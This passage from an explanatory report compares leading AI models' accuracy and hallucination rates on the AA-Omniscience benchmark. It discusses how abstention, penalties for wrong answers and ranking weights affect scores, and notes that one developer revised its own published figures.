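| GPT-6 Astra | Old | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Old | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | New | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

Anthropic's progress has come mainly from increasing its models' knowledge. Fable 5 set a record in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Fable 5 also passed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, an older model, so the score partly reflects that model. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, attempted 93.4% of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Fable 5, which left the net score unchanged.

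Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers was roughly half that of Fable 5.1, although the two results come from different versions of the test. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time. Raising its reasoning setting from "high" to the maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67.

OpenAI sharply reduced guessing, then seems to have lost some of the gain. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though the test had changed, which could explain part of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so a model can be highly accurate and still guess at many of the questions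 it can't answer.

Google's Gemini 4 models abstain far more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon in September, the lowest among leading models at the time. But Argon's accuracy was 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's and 5 points below the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. Argon may have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. On the new version of the test, Argon and the related Gemini 4 Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4%.

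LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%. It is tiny by current standards, with too few parameters to have stored most of the answers. Its low rate confirms that a model that does not know an answer does not have to make one up, and that the hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a model is.

Developers' own hallucination rates can differ greatly from outside measurements. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the rates in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to archived copies examined in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Both the original and revised rates are far below the 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol that Artificial Analysis found. The two companies must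 have measured different things, though both found that the newer model hallucinates less.

Which model scores highest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a deduction of one point per error, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 43 and 42 on the old version of the test. With a deduction of three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, the same answers would give Argon about 27 and Astra about 6. Fable 5.1, which had the most correct answers, would fall to about −4. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated the larger penalty.

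The main rankings have also begun to penalise guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Even though accuracy has twice the weight, a model with GPT-6 Astra's results would gain from one more guess only if its chance of being right were above roughly 80%, assuming the 5% depends on 100 minus the hallucination rate.
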